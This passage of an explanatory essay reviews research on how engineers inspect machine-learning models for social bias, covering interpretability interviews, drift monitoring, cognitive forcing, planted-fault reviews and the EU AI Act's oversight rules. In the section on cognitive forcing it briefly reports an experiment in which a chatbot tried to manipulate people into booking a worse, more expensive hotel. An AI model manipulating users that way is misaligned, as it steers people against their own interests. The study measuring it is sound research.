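The two cities are also unusual because they let outsiders inspect their systems. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code at the time. In Sweden, the social insurance agency refused to disclose its model's code or inputs. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* notes that this information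 would have helped show which characteristics the predictions relied on. The journalists had data on outcomes for different groups, but couldn't trace those outcomes to particular inputs.

Successes are likely to be missing from this record. If an engineer spots a fault in a curve and removes it before launch, there is usually no scandal and no reason for a journalist to ask about it. Interviews with engineers are one way to find out how often this happens.

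### What engineers use explanations for

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Seventeen of the practitioners described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers. The practitioners used explanations throughout their work. Before building a model, they discussed possible features with people who knew the field. While building it, they ranked the features to see whether the model looked plausible, tried it on unusual cases and compared it with earlier versions. Many considered comparing versions essential but had no standard method for it.

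The engineers looked beyond the top few features in a ranking. One consultant found the strongest features rather banal and learned more from the fifth or sixth. Reading further down the ranking might help engineers find social bias, since a term that harms a small group is likely to rank low.

They were less comfortable with post hoc explanations of single decisions. Many had experimented with LIME and SHAP but were generally uneasy about them. A data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because it gave very different results from run to run. SHAP was more consistent, but this person still wasn't sure it was good enough. These engineers seem more skeptical than one of Kaur's data scientists, who trusted a tool merely because it existed.

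Much of the demand for explanations came from people other than the engineers. Doctors who used a model for lung cancer decisions almost always wanted to know the reasons for a prediction. Sales staff at banks could be keener than customers to learn why a model had refused a loan, because they hoped to turn refusals into approvals. Auditors and compliance teams asked whether the model's features could break the law. Before building a model, one bank's engineers had to write down whom it would affect and why they believed it would not be biased.

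Hong and colleagues use the term "model breakers" for the people who look for problems in a model, including doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors. At one healthcare organisation, these people met the builders about every three weeks and told them what to improve. Letting them check the model is one of the better reasons to make it readable, because a doctor will know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and the builders may not.

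The same interviews also give some support to the worry about complacency. Builders wanted explanations partly to gain confidence in their models and partly to win their colleagues' trust. Both aims give them a reason to welcome an explanation that looks sensible. Amsterdam's experience with carefully chosen features shows that a statement written before a model exists can't establish that the model will be unbiased.

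We can't learn from the interviews how often explanations led anyone to find social bias. Hong and colleagues used their own contacts to recruit people with interpretability experience, so these practitioners probably used explanations more than most. The practitioners also described their own habits, and may work less carefully on a busy day than they said.

### How they watch for drift

Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed said that problems appeared only once a model was in use, when the world changed or the model made an unacceptable error. Someone then had to work out why. The fault sometimes lay outside the model. One engineer described struggling to tell whether a problem came from the model or the software around it, after a data scientist had advised reusing the previous settings. Another said that checking a model against two years of past data could take several days.

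Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, asked 13 practitioners what monitoring should include. All 13 mentioned the model's performance and drift in the data. Only five mentioned fairness, bias and keeping track of model versions. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells monitoring tools, and some interviewees were developing such tools, so the group was presumably more interested in monitoring than the average engineer.

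Tools usually detect drift by comparing a feature's values in the training data with its recent values. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest difference between the shares of old and new cases that fall below any one value. If 30% of the applicants in the training data had less than €1,000 in assets and 45% of recent applicants do, the statistic is at least 0.15. The engineer must decide whether a difference of that size matters. Shergadwala and colleagues distinguish this change in a feature's values from a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. For instance, applicants with few assets might start making more mistakes on a new form, even if there are no more such applicants than before.

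Either kind of monitoring can miss a new bias. Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants, and its false positive rate rises from 10% to 30% while everyone else's stays at 10%. The overall rate rises only to 11%. An engineer watching the overall rate could easily dismiss that as noise, although the model now wrongly flags the group three times as often. Shergadwala and colleagues give the same warning in general terms and recommend monitoring performance for each subgroup.

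One interviewee's team watched for changes in the model's predictions instead of measuring its performance. This is quicker because engineers don't have to wait for the true outcomes. In Amsterdam's pilot, this method could have shown that the model was flagging too many people, but not that its flags were wrong more often for women than for men. To find that, the team needed the investigators' findings and each applicant's sex.

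One organisation told Bhatt and colleagues it hoped explanations would make monitoring more useful by showing which drifting features matter to the model. With a model like Smart Check, an engineer could multiply the change in the number of applicants at each point on a curve by the curve's height there, then add up the results to see how much the average score had moved. The engineer would still have to do this separately for each group.

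### Fairness work under deadlines

*Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that computer scientists have developed a great many methods for measuring bias over the past decade, and that Dutch public bodies have written their own guidance. People don't always use these methods. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025) reviewed 35 studies that applied machine learning to public health in the Netherlands between 2021 and 2025. They found "pervasive gaps" in how the researchers identified, discussed and reported bias, even though all the studies had passed peer review.

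For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who study fairness. Even these specialists struggled to find time to involve social scientists or affected communities, because they also had to write proposals, find money and staff, get hold of data and models, and keep publishing papers. They made small compromises to fit in what they could, which Fahimi and colleagues call "tinkering". The paper also cites earlier research that found time limits, business goals and missing skills getting in the way of fairness work in companies.

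The ten were academics, and most had worked on the same European project, so their experience may not match that of an engineer with a product to launch. But if specialists have trouble finding the time, engineers who must meet many requirements besides fairness are unlikely to find it easier. A readable model could save them some of that time. It could also give them something to show a manager or an auditor instead of an outcome test, which takes longer because someone has to collect data on sex or nationality and wait for results.

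Written rules may help, though Rotterdam's progress has been slow. The city government adopted its first rules for governing algorithms in 2022 and has since been revising them, partly because of the audit office's advice (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). An evaluation for the city found that staff were still not aware enough of the issues and had done a lot but recorded little of it. Without those records, an engineer who takes over a model can't tell which groups anyone has tested, or why a colleague accepted an odd-looking feature.

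## Trials of ways to keep engineers checking

Written guidance is a common response to the worry that engineers don't check their models enough. *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such guidance changes what developers do. The study analysed a homework assignment of about eight hours by 124 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had some experience as data scientists, and 29% had worked in industry.

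The students received a neural network that grades eye damage from diabetes, meant for nurses and volunteers who screen patients with a smartphone. They had to explain both the model in general and its individual diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of six policies. Three were a single sentence asking for plain-language documentation, and the other three added a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was to preserve people's dignity in some policies and to help people work with AI in others, and the rest gave no purpose.

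Nearly all the students (98%) produced a picture highlighting parts of the eye, usually with a ready-made tool. But the researchers judged only 2% of the solutions clear to people without technical training. Neither the length of the policy nor its purpose made a significant difference. Thirty-one students claimed to have evidence that their language was accessible, but the researchers agreed with only two of them.

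The longer policy led more students to cover some items that the short one left out, such as how to report a problem, though most students still omitted them. Almost nobody named the organisation responsible for the system, even though the first sentence of every policy required it.

Neither policy asked for results by group, but 21% of the students broke down the model's performance by age, gender or severity. Some printed a table showing which groups the model performed worse for, but did not advise health workers to take extra care with those groups. So even an engineer who runs an outcome test may not act on the results.

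The experiment provides only limited evidence about complacency. The students' task was to explain a model to other people, not to find faults in it. The researchers also invented the patients' ages and genders, so the study can't show whether guidance helps anyone find a real bias. Some students compared their policies with one another, which may have reduced the differences between groups.

### Answering before the machine does

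A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think while they decide. Gajos and colleagues tested three with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

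Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
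| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong by 0.66 standard deviations and reduced over-reliance by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects are worthwhile, but people with forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Going by the paper's averages, they were right about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately.

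The figures combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more from them.

Researchers haven't tested this on engineers examining a model. An engineer could do something similar by writing down, before opening any plots, which features should matter and in which direction. Like reading the model, making these predictions would probably help most with finding faults that contradict what engineers believe. Someone who expected a career gap to count against applicants would see that it did in the hiring model, and might feel reassured.

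Later studies of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved how people relied on AI, but lists feature-based explanations as having no effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people made choices while talking to a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example into booking a worse and more expensive hotel. Without help, people followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A brief, well-timed warning reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others.

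*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study that is closer to the problem of social bias. Vejandla and colleagues found that cognitive forcing did not reduce bias when people made decisions about mental health emergencies with help from a biased AI.

People may not notice when a measure meant to keep them checking has failed. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a standard case with or without an exercise meant to counter cognitive bias. The exercise did not make their diagnoses more accurate, although they believed it worked. A team's confidence in its checklist is therefore weak evidence that the checklist catches problems.

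Simple warnings look more promising, at least for users. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments on medical decisions for *Warning people about the risk of AI error* and found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Emphasising how often the AI was wrong worked better than emphasising how often it was right. In the apartment-price experiments, flagging an unusual case also helped people correct the model.

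### Making a check cheaper than the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

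Five studies tested this with 731 crowd workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

The effects below are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points. The last column gives the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under that model.

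| Change | Reduction in over-reliance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Path drawn on a small maze (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Path drawn on a medium maze (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Path drawn on a large maze (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Path drawn instead of described in words, large maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer, large maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

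Explanations clearly reduced over-reliance only on the large maze, which was hard to solve without help. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. In the most obvious version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the AI's wrong answers. Only 15 people saw that version, so this result is less certain.

These findings matter for the dispute about transparency because explanations reduced over-reliance without forcing. Hiding part of the explanation also seems unnecessary. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) compared full, partial and no explanations in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

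However, a path that goes through a wall is an unusually good explanation, because it proves that the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that SHAP gives only a rough idea of why a model produced an output and may not show whether the output is correct. The asthma weight was almost as obviously wrong to a doctor, but even the clearest plot of the career-gap penalty would not show whether the hiring model was fair.

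The maze results are compatible with Kaur and colleagues' experiment, even though practitioners with ready-made plots in that experiment worked faster and got more answers wrong. Those plots made it easier to find a plausible answer, but not much easier to check one. By the same reasoning, engineers might check for social bias more often if their software showed each group's error rates next to the model's curves, so that they didn't have to find the data and write the code themselves. No study described here has tested this on engineers.

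The effect of the bonus also suggests that what engineers gain from finding a fault influences whether they keep checking. A company that rewards engineers only for releasing models on time gives them a reason to stop.

### Working practices

Several practices could keep engineers checking a model without making it less transparent. No controlled trial has tested any of them with engineers looking for social bias in their own models, so the support for each comes from other settings or from argument alone.

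One way to keep engineers checking is to have them run the outcome test by group before they read any explanation of the model. Good evidence supports the test, which is how Amsterdam's team found the bias in Smart Check, but the case for running it first rests on argument. An engineer who already knows that a model accepts fewer women has a reason to look for the cause, while one who starts with a sensible-looking formula may never run the test.

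An outcome test can also cause complacency if its sample is too small. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of people with valid claims in one group and 15% in another. Engineers would need about 700 such people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With 100 in each, they would usually find no significant difference and might conclude that the model was fair.

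Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, suggest that software for building models could warn engineers about small groups and about true rates that differ between groups. They also propose "intentional friction", steps that make engineers stop and reflect before accepting a suggested model, because they worry that engineers will otherwise assume the software has taken care of fairness. They argue for these measures without testing them, and the mixed results of cognitive forcing are a reason to run tests before relying on them.

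A second practice is to plant faults and see whether reviewers find them. Kaur and colleagues used planted faults to measure how much data scientists miss, and a company could use them to estimate how many real faults remain. If reviewers find six of eight planted faults, or 75%, and three real ones, the best estimate is that they missed one of four real faults.

That estimate assumes planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, so the planted faults need to include proxies as well as weights with the wrong sign. Reviewers should also see some sound models, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Only argument supports the idea that planting faults regularly would keep engineers alert.

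Some indirect evidence supports having engineers write down hypotheses about which biases to look for. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 people, a warning about spurious signals, combined with concept scores, led people to reject the faulty model. But engineers would have to work out what to suspect without a warning from researchers. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for starting with people's hypotheses, on the grounds that forcing designs still explain only the machine's recommendation and offer little help with the alternatives.

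A useful hypothesis would name a group, a measure and a result that would count against it. For the hiring model, an engineer might write, "More women than men have career gaps, so the model will reject more qualified women." The engineer then knows what data to get, which wouldn't be clear from a general instruction to look for bias. The risk is that engineers check only the hypotheses on their list. Amsterdam's team tested the groups it had thought of, which did not include parents. Weerts and colleagues warn that it is often hard to predict which groups a model will fail.

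The evidence for independent review comes mostly from records of deployed systems, such as journalists' and auditors' findings in Amsterdam and Rotterdam. These records can't show how often reviewers miss a bias, because they leave out any bias that everyone missed.

If two reviewers each independently have a 25% chance of noticing a fault, there is a 44% chance that at least one of them will. If both overlook the same things, the second adds nothing. Two engineers who both think a career gap is a fair reason to reject someone are not independent, even if they work for different companies. A reviewer from a group that the model might harm could add more.

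Wrong suggestions can sway even experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Reading the builders' account of why a model is fair may influence reviewers in a similar way, so it seems sensible for them to test the model first. That advice, too, is an inference from studies of users.

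### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some kinds of checking for high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and for decisions about public benefits. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* that the Act mainly addresses providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A city that builds its own welfare model can be both a provider and a deployer.

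Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people, which comes close to requiring an outcome test by group. The Act does not require a glass-box model or any particular explanation tool.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use the system. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

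These rules deal with automation bias in people who use a finished system, such as caseworkers. They don't directly address an engineer who sees a plausible curve during development and decides not to test further. The Act requires providers to manage risks and examine their data for possible bias, so an engineer's employer may require more checks, but the Act doesn't specify much of the method.

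Independent review is not always compulsory either. According to Hummel and colleagues, depending on the type of system, either the provider certifies that it has met the requirements or an accredited outside organisation, called a notified body, assesses the system. The students' confidence in their own explanations is one reason to be wary of self-assessment, although a company's compliance staff may be more critical than students arguing for a good grade.

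European standards bodies are writing technical standards that will set out the requirements in more detail. In the students' experiment, detail helped most when it named an item they would otherwise have left out. A standard that specified which error rates providers should report, for which groups and with how many people in each, would be easier to check than a general demand for transparency.

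An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
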